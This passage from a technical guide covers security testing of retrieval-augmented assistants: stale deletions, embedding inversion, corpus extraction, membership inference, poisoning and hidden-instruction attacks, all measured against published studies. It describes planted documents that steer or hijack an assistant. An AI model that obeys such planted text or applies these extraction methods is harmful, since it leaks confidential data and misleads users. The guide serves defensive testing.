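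*Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems* (2026) reports how long a connector took to index added documents, though not how long it took to remove deleted ones. The connector checked for changes every two seconds. On average, 39 test documents entered the index 911 milliseconds after being saved, and the slowest took 2,026 milliseconds. The average delay was therefore about half the polling interval, and the longest was about the full interval. If a company's connector runs once a night, a tester who deletes a file just before the run will record a delay of a few minutes, but a file that an employee deletes just after the run will stay in the index for about a day. Testers should therefore make changes at different times and report the longest delay.

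The fortieth document in the experiment entered the index but ranked 12th, outside the ten results that counted as retrievable. A deletion test can go wrong in the same way, because a document that has dropped out of the top five may still be in the index. The tester therefore needs to look the document up by its identifier as well as ask the question.

The tester should revoke access both by changing a folder's permissions and by removing a person from a group. A change to a folder's permissions has to reach every chunk of every file in it. If the system reads a person's groups only at login, removing them from a group may have no effect until they log in again. The tester should keep the old session open to check for this.

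*Corrections.* The tester changes the Carlisle relocation allowance from £4,130 to £4,350 and checks that the new chunk is present and the old one is gone. If both are present, the model may give either sum. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, cites a study by Yadav in which standard RAG systems returned outdated facts 15–40% of the time when the underlying knowledge changed. Checking a document's origin doesn't help, because the old memo is a genuine company document. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) makes this point about memory systems for AI agents and argues that a system should check whether a record is still valid when it reads it.

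Some caches reuse an answer when a new question resembles an old one, so the tester should also ask the cached question in different words. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) calls a cached answer stale if any of its source pages has changed since the system stored the answer. A cache that follows this rule should pass the correction test but could fail the revocation test, because changing who may read a memo doesn't change its text.

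*Deletions.* One deletion can have several times to removal. For the deleted HR file in the invented company's indexing claim, the results might look like this:

| Where a copy may remain | Test | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Look up each chunk; repeat the questions | 14 minutes |
| Answer cache | Repeat an earlier question, unchanged and reworded | 9 hours |
| Index files on disk | Search the files for the chunks and their embeddings | Still present after 7 days |
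| Last backup before the deletion | Restore it in the test environment and search again | 35 days, when the backup expires |

The claim allowed one hour for the index and any cache, so the company fails on the cache. It also fails on the index files if "index" in the claim meant everything on disk, but not if it meant only what the retriever can return.

Many vector databases hide a deleted record without erasing it. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, and deleted 500 of them. The database then returned nothing for the deleted records, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from its files. In Weaviate, another open-source vector database, the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. The researchers couldn't read Weaviate's file format, so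 the growth only suggests that the embeddings were still there.

Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes deleted content from the new files but leaves it in earlier copies. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), which proposes a way to contain poisoned documents, advises operators to keep a record of every removal and apply it whenever they restore or rebuild the index, for as long as old copies exist. The restored backup in the table tests whether the company does this. According to *Always-On Agents*, a deleted document's influence may also survive in summaries and cached prompts.

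### Recovering text from embeddings

Many indexes store each chunk's text beside its embedding because the retriever has to return text. Someone who obtains the index files may therefore be able to read that text without any special technique. A tester should first check whether the index stores text this way. In their review, Bodea and colleagues found no mention of protecting this stored text.

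If the copy contains only embeddings, the tester tries to turn them back into words. Chakraborttii and colleagues used Vec2Text, a published tool that guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one and revises the guess. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score for 500 deleted Wikipedia passages was 0.207.

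The researchers compare this score with 0.000 for embeddings they had encrypted before discarding the key. A better baseline is the score of about 0.073 in the same paper for embeddings with so much added noise that they lost almost all resemblance to the originals. The tool still scored above zero on these because any fluent English shares some words with the target. The recovered text scored clearly above this baseline but was far from a copy of the target.

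Counting recovered facts gives a better idea of the harm. From 98 short biographies of living people, the tool recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. In a set of 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered the correct surname in 49.9%. To test whether these matches could be due to chance, the researchers ran the tool on 200 embeddings of random noise. Although 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, none matched a surname in the data. A tester should repeat this check, since a language model can produce names even from noise.

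A low recovery score may only mean that the tester used a weak tool. On real hospital notes, Vec2Text scored below 0.01. After the researchers trained it on medical text and changed how it generated its guesses, its score on the notes they retained rose to 0.232. It also scored only 0.020 on OpenAI embeddings, which nobody had trained it to invert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on defences for RAG systems in *Protection Is Not One Event* and concluded that a low recovery score after adding a defence means little unless the attack works without it. The company's tester should show that the tool can recover text from unprotected embeddings that the company's own model made from similar documents.

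### Extracting the corpus through questions

An attacker without the index files has to extract the text through the assistant. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six such attacks against four defences. Their corpora were medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopaedia. Five of the attacks combine text that steers the retriever with a command to repeat what it retrieves. The sixth, IKEA, asks ordinary-looking questions with no such command.

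The benchmark measures retrieval and answers separately. For retrieval, it divides the number of different target items found by the number of items retrieved, repeats included. If $\mathcal{R}^t$ is what the retriever returns in round $t$ of $T$, and $\mathcal{D}^*$ is what the attacker wants,

$$\mathrm{EE^R} = \frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{R}^t\right) \cap \mathcal{D}^*\right|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\mathcal{R}^t|}.$$

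A second measure compares each answer with the retrieved text, by shared wording (ROUGE-L) or similarity of meaning. A combined measure counts the target items that the system both retrieved and reproduced. The attack success rate is the share of queries that retrieve at least one target item and get an informative answer.

The threshold defence discards any item whose similarity to the query is too low.

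| Attack | How it chooses the steering text | No defence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | A language model writes a random sentence | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Joins random pieces of words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | Imitates the embeddings of ordinary English text | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Aims for regions far from the text already found | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | Alternates new topics with the text around earlier finds | 26.5% | 22.4% |
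| IKEA | Asks natural questions, favouring topics that have worked | 24.5% | 31.3% |

These percentages measure how many of the retrieved chunks are different, not how much of the corpus was recovered. If an attacker sends the invented company's assistant 200 questions and gets five chunks for each, a score of 60.9% would mean 609 different chunks out of 1,000. That would be 0.3% of an index of 200,000 chunks, but almost half of a corpus of 1,300 items. A tester who uses this measure should also report what share of the corpus the attack recovered.

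The formula may also explain why IKEA's score rises under the threshold. Discarding items shrinks the denominator, so the score can go up even if the attacker finds nothing more. IKEA also adapts its questions to earlier answers, so the threshold may have changed which questions it asked later.

DGEA had the highest score without a defence, but it worked well only if the attacker used the same embedding model as the retriever. CopyBreak and IKEA did about as well with a different model. All six attacks improved when the researchers made each query differ from the earlier ones. DGEA reached 67.2% and random embeddings reached 71.8%. A company that tests only with published attacks will probably underestimate what an attacker could retrieve.

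The defences differed in what they stopped. A classifier that rejects suspicious queries blocked most attack queries, but not IKEA's, which look innocent. Telling the model to summarise reduced copying for every attack. On a corpus of Vietnamese medical questions, it cut the shared-wording score of the random-token attack from 100 to 4.17, although the retriever returned just as much. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.5 or above brought retrieval close to zero for nearly every attack.

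A strict threshold also discards chunks that legitimate questions need. Qi and colleagues report a large drop in recall as the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7. In an earlier experiment by Zeng and colleagues, reported by Liu and colleagues, a similar defence lowered the quality score of ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13. Another defence, SAGE, rewrites the whole corpus so that nobody can copy the original wording. Qi and colleagues estimated that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would take more than ten days and cost about $6,100. A company whose documents keep changing would have to keep paying to rewrite them. The company's tester should run the 100 harmless questions with each defence on and off, because the company will eventually turn off a defence that employees can't work with.

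The benchmark's answering models date from 2024, so its results are more useful for comparing attacks and defences than for estimating how much a current model would reveal. Bodea and colleagues also found very few studies that tested live RAG systems.

### Leaks that build up over many answers

Testers can use the retrieval log to check whether the system retrieved a forbidden chunk, and markers, invented facts and similarity scores to check whether the chunk's contents reached an answer. Neither check detects an attacker who reconstructs a document from many answers that each look harmless.

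Liu and colleagues showed that blocking copied text does not always stop facts from leaking. With a guard that stops the model from copying runs of eight words, copying of longer passages fell to 0.0%, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the earlier answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The benchmark results for IKEA show a similar gap. On the Vietnamese corpus, its retrieval score was 24.17% but its shared-wording score was only 1.98, so a tester who searched the answers for copied passages would have reported almost no leak. Of the 118 papers Liu and colleagues surveyed, only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it.

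To measure how much of a document one account can extract over many questions, the tester first lists the facts in a seeded document, perhaps 40 of them. After a long series of questions from that account, the tester counts how many of the facts can be learned from the combined answers. This matters most where employees may ask about a document but may not have all of it. For instance, the legal department might let staff ask what notice period a supplier contract requires, but not want anyone to reassemble its negotiating handbook. Because each answer would be permitted on its own, the company has to decide beforehand how many of the 40 facts one person may collect.

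### Testing whether a document is in the corpus

Sometimes the presence of a document in the corpus is itself confidential. For example, a supplier who has drafted a legal threat might want to know whether the company's lawyers already have a copy. Trying to find out whether a corpus contains a particular document is called membership inference. *DCMI* (2025), which presents one such attack, defines it as a function $\mathcal{A}$ that takes a document $x$, the corpus $\mathcal{R}_D$ and the attacker's outside knowledge $\Omega$, and returns 1 if it judges that $x$ is in the corpus and 0 if not. The paper considers attackers with different amounts of access, from the strongest, who already have about 1,000 documents from the corpus, to the weakest, who can only send questions about the document they are testing.

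An attacker can test whether a document is in the system's collection by asking questions about its subject. If the assistant answers detailed questions much better than it could have without the document, the document is probably there. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses natural questions, which existing detectors missed. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) needs only five questions per document.

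To test whether an attacker can tell which documents a system holds, the tester writes a set of similar documents, ingests a random half and keeps the rest out. The attack then scores every document on how likely it is to have been ingested. The split is random because, if the ingested half were all HR memos and the other half all recipes, the attack could succeed just by telling memos from recipes. The documents should also be new, since a model trained on a text can answer questions about it without retrieving it.

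The usual summary of an attack's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ingested document scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attack with a mediocre AUC may still identify a few documents almost with certainty, so testers also report the share of ingested documents it finds while wrongly naming only a small share of outside documents, such as 1%. *Riddle Me This!* reports both measures. Its attack had a high AUC in every setting, but in some cases it found fewer documents at a low error rate than an older attack did. Measuring a 1% error rate takes a large test set, because with only 50 documents kept out of the corpus, a single mistake gives an error rate of 2%.

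The most informative run for the invented company uses the staff account and documents in the HR folder. If the permission filter excludes those documents before the search, they cannot affect the answers, and the AUC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher AUC means that information about them still reaches the staff account, perhaps through response times, a shared cache or a refusal that the assistant gives only when the document exists.

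## Testing planted documents and hidden instructions

A planted wiki page does harm only if the ingestion pipeline indexes it and the retriever selects it for a question someone actually asks. The model then has to rely on the page's false facts or follow its hidden instruction, and the result has to reach a person or another system.

### Measuring each step

The tester measures a rate for each step, counting only the documents that got through the step before. In this invented example, a tester plants 100 wiki pages by the ordinary route, each aimed at one question. The pipeline indexes 92 of them, the retriever selects 46 of those 92, and the model follows 23 of those 46:

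$$\frac{92}{100}\times\frac{46}{92}\times\frac{23}{46}=0.92\times0.50\times0.50=0.23$$

If the planted pages contain false facts, the harm is done once the model repeats them in an answer. A planted instruction may need one more step to cause harm. For example, if the model writes a link to the tester's server in 23 answers but the chat window loads none of the links, no data leaves the company.

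Suppose a second assistant also has an end-to-end rate of 23%, but its pipeline indexes 98 pages, its retriever selects 25 of them and its model follows the instructions in 23.

| | Indexed | Retrieved, of those indexed | Followed, of those retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 92% | 50% | 50% | 23% |
| Second assistant | 98% | 26% | 92% | 23% |

The second assistant depends almost entirely on its retriever to stop planted pages. An attacker who learned to write pages that rank higher could approach a 90% success rate (0.98 × 0.92), provided the model kept following the instructions in them as often. Its engineers should therefore work on how the model treats retrieved text. In the first assistant, the retriever and the model each stop half of what reaches them. The tester should also find out whether a filter rejected the eight pages that never entered the first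 assistant's index or the parser failed on them.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to attacks on the lasting memory of AI agents, multiplying the rates of injection, retrieval and use. For one type of retrieval, it borrows the rate of use measured under another and marks the product as approximate. The product is exact only if each rate is measured on the documents that passed the previous step. A tester who pastes pages into the prompt and finds that the model follows half of them can't just multiply that half by a retrieval rate, because the pages that rank well may be more or less likely to be followed than the rest.

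Published success rates often measure only part of an attack. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, tested a filter that removes planted passages after retrieval. With four planted passages for every genuine one, it cut attack success against Google's Gemini model from 0.89 to 0.02. The study assumes that the retriever ranks every planted passage above the genuine ones, so neither figure measures how often an attacker would achieve that ranking. *InceptionRAG* (2026) tests defences only on attacks that succeeded without them. If 60% of attacks succeed undefended and half of those get past the defence, the success rate is 50% among the attacks tested but 30% among all attacks.

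The tester also has to wait until a planted document can take effect. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) measured this delay in the assistant Copilot by asking the same question until the answer changed. When one malicious document was already in place, some later ones took effect much sooner. Planted documents can evidently influence each other, so the tester should put different attacks in separate copies of the index.

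### Where attacks fail on the way to the model

Many studies of prompt injection assume that the system has already retrieved the planted document. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, compared this shortcut with complete runs on a collection of Amazon products. Each attack altered one product's description to make the assistant recommend that product. A first search returned ten products, a re-ranker passed five of them to the model, and the model recommended three. The attacked product had ranked tenth, so the model would not have seen it without the attack.

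The percentages below are averages of the results for keyword search and embedding search. The middle columns show the published rate for each step divided by the rate for the previous step.

| Attack | Access it needs | Retrieved | Passed on, of those retrieved | Recommended, of those passed on | End to end | Same, with retrieval assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to override the task | None to any model | 59% | 35% | 72% | 15% | 44% |
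| Description rewritten by a language model (CORE-reason) | Can see the system's outputs | 95% | 71% | 79% | 54% | 50% |
| Another rewriting attack (TAP) | Can see the system's outputs | 88% | 49% | 94% | 40% | 57% |
| Three attacks computed from the model's internals | Full access to the model | 75% | 5% | 34% | 1% | 2% |

The model usually obeyed the fixed instruction when the instruction reached it, but the extra text made the description match the question less closely, so the search often dropped the product. A tester who assumed the product would always be retrieved would have reported a success rate about three times too high for this attack and slightly underestimated CORE-reason, whose descriptions matched the question better after the attack. The attacks that needed the most access did worst, mainly because their designers had targeted the model's final answer and not the re-ranker.

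Yin and colleagues used one small model, Qwen3-8B, as both re-ranker and answering model, and chose it partly because it is easy to attack, so a company may well see different percentages with its own assistant. The differences between the columns are more useful because they show how an attack that looks strong at one step can fail at another.

A planted document doesn't have to rank first. Across all seven attacks in the study, 80% of the products that started in tenth place made it through the first search, as did 88.5% of those that started in sixth. The researchers also swapped the attacked product between sixth and tenth place in an otherwise unchanged list. The re-ranker was more likely to promote the product from tenth place than from sixth, while a model that read the list directly was less likely to recommend it from tenth. Testers should therefore record the planted chunk's rank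 before and after re-ranking, and report how often the model follows it at each rank.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) counts how often a planted document ranks first and how often one appears anywhere in the retrieved results. It warns that both counts include documents planted for a different question. A tester who plants 100 pages about related HR subjects can avoid this problem by putting a different marker string in each page and counting only the page meant for the question.

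### Telling a false answer from an obeyed instruction

Corpus poisoning succeeds when the assistant gives the false answer, and indirect prompt injection succeeds when the model carries out the planted instruction. A test for one can easily miss the other. An injected instruction might make the assistant add a link that sends the user's question to an outside server, but a fact-checker would still pass the answer if it stated the severance terms correctly. A test that checks whether the model followed planted instructions would miss a wiki page that gives the wrong notice period, because the page contains no instruction.

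To detect poisoning, the tester has to examine what the answer claims. *InceptionRAG* searches each answer for the attacker's chosen answer or a paraphrase of it. In *ToxicRAG*, a second language model judges the answers. An attack counts as successful only if the answer asserts the false claim and the assistant didn't make that claim before the poisoning. Both methods require the tester to know the target answer.

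*MIRAGE* (2025) gives its judge the trusted source document and asks whether the answer could have come from that document alone. This can catch false statements that the tester didn't foresee, but it also counts anything the model made up by itself. To separate the model's own errors from those caused by the planted documents, the tester would need to score the same questions without those documents. The choice of scoring rule can change the measured rate a good deal.

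Some poisoning involves no false statements. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) deals with planted text that pushes the assistant towards one side of a disputed question. For example, an employee might plant pages that list only the drawbacks of a rival supplier. Since the pages contain no false statement to find, the tester has to compare the slant of many answers with and without them.

Hidden instructions are easier to test because the tester can choose one with a visible and harmless effect, such as adding a marker string to the answer or requesting a page from the tester's server. The tester then searches the trace (the record of the model's actions) and the server's log for the marker or the request.

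Security products can miss the same attacks that tests miss. Yin and colleagues tried Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for injected instructions, on equal numbers of attacked and clean product descriptions. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, was 95.6% for the fixed override instruction but 0.5% or less for the two rewriting attacks that worked best end to end.

### One planted document or five

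Many poisoning tests plant five documents for each question, a setting that comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker in that paper chooses a question and a false answer, and can add texts to the corpus but cannot read it or query the answering model. The attacker may or may not have access to the retriever. Even without this access, planting five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine texts made the system give the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public dataset with answers in Wikipedia.

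Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet for the attack to work. The retriever must select it, and the model must give the false answer when that text is its only context. These correspond to the second and third steps of the chain. They assume that the attacker can add the texts, so their 97% success rate doesn't account for planted texts lost during ingestion.

A typical prompt has places for five retrieved texts, so five planted texts can fill them all and leave no genuine text to contradict them. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) ran the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted text and with five. With five, successes out of 100 rose from 42 to 59 on Natural Questions and from 35 to 77 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The judge was uncertain about another 9 to 25 answers in each run.

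*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved results. The runs with one text cast doubt on this as a general rule, and *Prevented is Not Protected* also found that one planted passage alone could reproduce most of the successes. The number still matters to the company, because editing one wiki page is much less conspicuous than creating five about the same subject. Its tester should try both one page and five, and report the results separately.

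PoisonedRAG also assumes the attacker knows the exact wording of the question. An employee planting a false severance page can guess the subject of colleagues' questions but not how they will phrase them. Xu and colleagues found that 14 of 15 evaluation studies mainly used a fixed set of questions or cases. Testers can make the test more realistic by having one person write the planted pages from a list of subjects and another write the questions without seeing the pages.

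### When the corpus already holds the right answer

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question-answering datasets. They also made a medium and a large expansion of each dataset by adding more texts that contain the correct answers. They tested each type of attack on 100 questions for which the system didn't give the attacker's answer before the attack. The retriever passed five texts to GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers averaged the results of five runs.

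These are the success rates of four of the attacks on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Access to the retriever | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | None | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection, tuned to the retriever | Full | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | None | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject (makes the system refuse) | None | 85% | 3% | 2% |

The benchmark also reports a retrieval F1 score for each attack, which reaches 1 when the retriever returns all the planted texts and nothing else. PoisonedRAG's F1 score halved on the medium expansion, from 0.96 to 0.48, while its success rate fell by more than four-fifths. The retriever found fewer planted texts, and the model also seems to have followed a smaller share of those it received, probably because correct texts now appeared beside them. CorruptRAG-AK had a lower F1 score, 0.40, but succeeded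 far more often. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its emphasis on making each text persuasive. In their introduction, they describe a related attack, CorruptRAG-AS, as the resilient one, but in their results its success rate fell to 14% and then to zero.

A company's documents may resemble either the original datasets or the expansions, depending on the question. The rules on annual leave might appear in the handbook and twenty wiki pages, and the Carlisle relocation allowance in only one memo. Most questions in the original Natural Questions likewise retrieved only one correct text. The tester can count the correct chunks that each question retrieves from the clean snapshot, then report attack success separately for questions with one correct chunk and those with several. An average over both could hide a serious weakness in subjects that only one document covers.

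An attack's published success rate is a poor predictor of its success in another test, even on the same dataset. PoisonedRAG achieved 62% in this benchmark, compared with 97% in the original study. Zhang and colleagues think most of the gap comes from using a different answering model, since the original is no longer available. Two other attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, also did much worse than originally reported, with success rates of 35% and 0% on Natural Questions.

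Six of the seven defences left PoisonedRAG with a success rate of at least 31% on the original dataset. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model answers, cut the rate to 5%. However, TrustRAG may also make ordinary answers worse. The Phantom attack failed completely even without a defence, so its run is close to normal use, and in that run TrustRAG lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 82%. Defences did better against attacks that make the model refuse to answer. InstructRAG cut the success rate of one such attack from 87% to zero but reduced PoisonedRAG's only to 57%, so a company that tested it only against refusal attacks would greatly overestimate its protection.

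The attacks were also weaker in longer conversations, because the system rewrote each question using the earlier turns and so retrieved different texts. If employees mostly use the assistant in long conversations, the tester should run the attacks in long conversations too.

### Damage other than a false answer

The attacks in Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, cover several kinds of damage that a search for one false answer would miss. The benchmark contains 100 sets of questions and passages based on Chinese news from August and September 2024, and has four attack tasks:

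- *Silver noise* adds many passages that contain part of the answer, which can crowd out the rest.
- *Inter-context conflict* adds slightly altered copies of genuine passages that contradict the originals.
- *Soft ads* blend promotion into genuine text.
- *White denial of service* uses a false safety warning about the other passages to make the model refuse.

The researchers tested 14 retrievers, filters and models, and found the systems vulnerable to all four tasks. They inserted the attack texts at three points: in the corpus, among the retrieved passages, and among the passages left after filtering. Comparing the results shows what each component contributes. If an advertisement appears in answers when inserted after the filter but not before it, the filter is probably removing it.

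SafeRAG sums up retrieval in one score, which averages the share of genuine passages found and the share of attack passages kept out:

$$RA=\frac{\mathrm{Recall}(gc)+(1-\mathrm{Recall}(ac))}{2}$$

Here $gc$ stands for the genuine passages and $ac$ for the attack passages. A retriever that returns every passage of both kinds scores 0.5 and exposes the model to every attack. One that returns nothing is safe but useless, and it also scores 0.5. A security report should therefore give recall separately for genuine and attack passages.

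### Whether public results carry over to company documents

Most of these figures come from encyclopaedia or news text. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, compared Wikipedia with 67,941 posts from a security forum and 156,777 documents from a network security company. The attacker needs write access to the corpus and knowledge of the embedding model or a similar one. The attacker plants two documents, and the attack succeeds only if the retriever selects both. Thornton also required stealth, with the documents appearing in the results for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

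On Wikipedia, none of the 25 attacks succeeded by these criteria, although the retriever selected both planted documents every time. The attacks failed only because the retriever also selected the documents for harmless questions, which wouldn't matter to an attacker who wanted as many readers as possible. On the forum, the retriever selected both documents in 19 of 50 attempts, and only three of those 19 attacks were also stealthy. Wikipedia was therefore harder to attack by Thornton's overall measure, but easier if the attacker only needed to get the documents to the model.

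The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 25 attacks competed with a sample of only 2,000 Wikipedia articles. However, in a smaller trial with the ten highest-ranked results from each corpus, the retriever selected both documents in all nine attempts on Wikipedia and in four of nine on the forum.

The clearest warning came from tests on the company documents. In three scenarios, attack documents written for other corpora were never retrieved, but after Thornton rewrote them with the help of the company's embedding model, they ranked first or second in all three. The change of corpus may not fully explain the initial failure, because the first set had also been written for a different embedding model. Three scenarios from a single researcher can't establish a success rate, but they show that a tester who tried only ready-made documents would have passed a system that was vulnerable to a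 better-informed attacker.

Thornton also put the planted documents directly in the prompts of five models. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and in 14 of 15 with Llama 4, so switching the answering model can greatly change the third rate in the chain.

The invented company can borrow kinds of attack from public studies, but it has to measure their success rates itself. Its tester should write planted pages in the wiki's format and vocabulary, test them against the company's snapshot, and repeat the test when the embedding model or the answering model changes.

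### Forged dates and sources

A planted page can also carry a false author, source or date. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents an attack that plants a single document and uses claims of official endorsement and recent dates to outweigh what the model learned in training. A tester can check whether such labels influence the company's assistant by changing only the labels. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) does this with dates, adding artificial publication dates to otherwise unchanged documents and measuring how much they affect a re-ranker's ordering.

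For example, the tester might prepare four copies of the false severance page. Two list the HR department as author and two list an ordinary employee. In each pair, one copy is dated last week and the other four years ago. The tester puts each copy in its own index so that the four don't compete, then asks the same 40 questions of each, for 160 runs in all. If the model repeats the false terms in 8 of 40 answers with the old date and ordinary author, and in 22 of 40 with the new date and HR's name, the labels have raised the end-to-end rate from 20% to 55%. The retrieval log shows whether the labels improved the page's rank or made the model more likely to repeat the false terms once it had retrieved the page.

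The tester should forge only what an attacker could forge. Wiki software usually records the real author and time of each edit, but whoever makes a PDF can set the author and date in its properties. Anyone can type "Approved by HR" at the top of a page. The trace shows which of these details the model received. If the prompt template puts a PDF's properties in the same field as the wiki's own records, nothing in the model's input distinguishes a forged date from a real one.

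The assistant is sometimes right to prefer recent documents. After a correction such as the change to the Carlisle allowance, it should prefer the later memo if both are still in the index. An engineer might fix a failed correction test by telling the model to trust the newest document, but this would also make a forged date more effective. The tester should therefore rerun both the correction test and the forged-date test after that change.

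## Comparison conditions and scoring rules

Suppose the invented company installs a filter that should remove planted text from the retrieved chunks. The tester plants 100 wiki pages, asks one question about each, and finds that the assistant repeats only 4 of the planted claims. The filter may deserve the credit. But the attack may have been too weak to fool any assistant, the retriever may never have selected the planted pages, or the scorer may have overlooked successful attacks. (The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a success.)

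| Other cause of a low rate | Evaluation control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | Ask the same questions with the filter off | The attack rarely succeeds there either |
| Planted pages not retrieved | Search the trace for each page's marker string at the point where chunks reach the filter | Most markers are missing |
| Faulty scorer | Have people label a sample of the answers | People find successes that the scorer missed |

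If the attack often succeeds with the filter off, the markers reach the filter, and people agree with the scorer, the filter is the most likely cause of the low success rate with it on.

The tester also needs a run in which ordinary, harmless pages of similar length and subject replace the planted ones. With this run, the tester can distinguish the model's own mistakes from those the planted pages cause, and see whether the filter removes genuine chunks.

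### Making sure the attack works

Published tests often use weak attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) criticises several defences that their designers tested mainly with a single planted instruction, such as one to print the word "Hacked". A model can learn to ignore that instruction and still obey others.

An attack that works on a model alone may also fail on a RAG system. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Jailbreaks tuned on models without retrieval mostly failed once the prompt also contained retrieved documents. A tester who used them to evaluate a new filter would see few attacks succeed even if the filter did nothing.

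Switching the defence off reveals this problem. If the tester can't switch it off because it is part of the model's training, the nearest substitute is to run the attack on a similar model without that training.

An attack that works on an undefended system can still make a defence look more effective than it is. *Prevented is Not Protected*, by Dahal and Xiong, tested two detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retrieval scores look unusual. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 attacks that succeeded without it, but with five planted passages, neither stopped any of the 96 that did. All five retrieved passages were then planted, so the detectors probably had no scores from genuine passages to compare them with.

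### Four matched conditions

Dahal and Xiong compare four answers to each question. The system retrieves either from the clean corpus or from a corpus with planted passages, and answers with the defence off or on. The question, the attacker's target answer, the model and its settings stay the same across all four. For each corpus, the retrieved passages are also the same with the defence off and on.

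An answer is "positive" if the scorer finds the attacker's target answer in it. Let $r_{sd}$ be the share of positive answers, where $s$ is $c$ for clean or $p$ for poisoned retrieval, and $d$ is 0 with the defence off or 1 with it on. Two measures describe how individual answers change under poisoned retrieval:

- $P$, the prevented failures, is the share of questions whose answer is positive without the defence and negative with it.
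- $J$, the introduced failures, is the share whose answer is negative without the defence and positive with it.

The net reduction is

$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}.$$

The change on clean retrieval is

$$H = r_{c1} - r_{c0},$$

so a positive $H$ means that the defence makes the attacker's answer more common even when nobody has planted anything. Finally, the contrast $\Gamma$ measures how much the defence shrinks the gap between poisoned and clean retrieval:

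$$\Gamma = (r_{p0} - r_{c0}) - (r_{p1} - r_{c1}) = N + H.$$

The researchers applied these measures to TrustRAG, the defence that combines filtering with changes to how the model answers. They used 100 HotpotQA questions, with one PoisonedRAG passage planted for each. At first they counted an answer as positive whenever it contained the attacker's target as a string of text:

| Positive answers out of 100 | Defence off | Defence on |
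|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned retrieval | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 failures, and a report that counted only these would say that it stopped a third of the 60 successful attacks. But it also introduced 20 failures on other questions, so $N = 0$. On clean retrieval, the number of positive answers rose by 12, so $H = 12$ and

$$\Gamma = (60-17)-(60-29) = 43-31 = 12.$$

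The gap between poisoned and clean retrieval shrank only because the clean answers got worse. The assistant gave no fewer positive answers under attack, so the contrast of 12 percentage points does not reflect a gain. Dahal and Xiong therefore report $N$, $H$ and $\Gamma$ together with the number of positive answers under attack.

Counting only prevented failures can make a harmful change look useful. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. It prevented 7 failures but introduced 19, raising the total from 60 to 72. An engineer might add such an instruction without testing it because it seems unlikely to do harm.

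With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for TrustRAG's $N$ ran from −12 to 13, so the result of zero doesn't rule out a modest improvement or loss. The researchers also adapted the defences for their own test system, so these figures may not hold for the original versions.

Success also has to be counted the same way in each condition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another. The first had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed to succeed only once, while the second had a single try. An attack with a 1% chance per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The company's tester could make the same mistake by asking each question ten times with the filter off and once with it on.

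### How the scorer changed the verdict

String matching counts any response that contains the attacker's answer as a successful attack, even if the response rejects that answer. For example, if a wiki page falsely says that severance is two weeks' pay, string matching would count the reply "One page says two weeks, but the HR policy says six" as a successful attack, even though it is a good answer.

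Dahal and Xiong therefore gave the saved answers to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and asked whether each one endorsed the attacker's target. This model judge saw the question, the target, the correct answer and the system's answer, but not whether the defence was on. On the same HotpotQA outputs, the two scorers gave these results:

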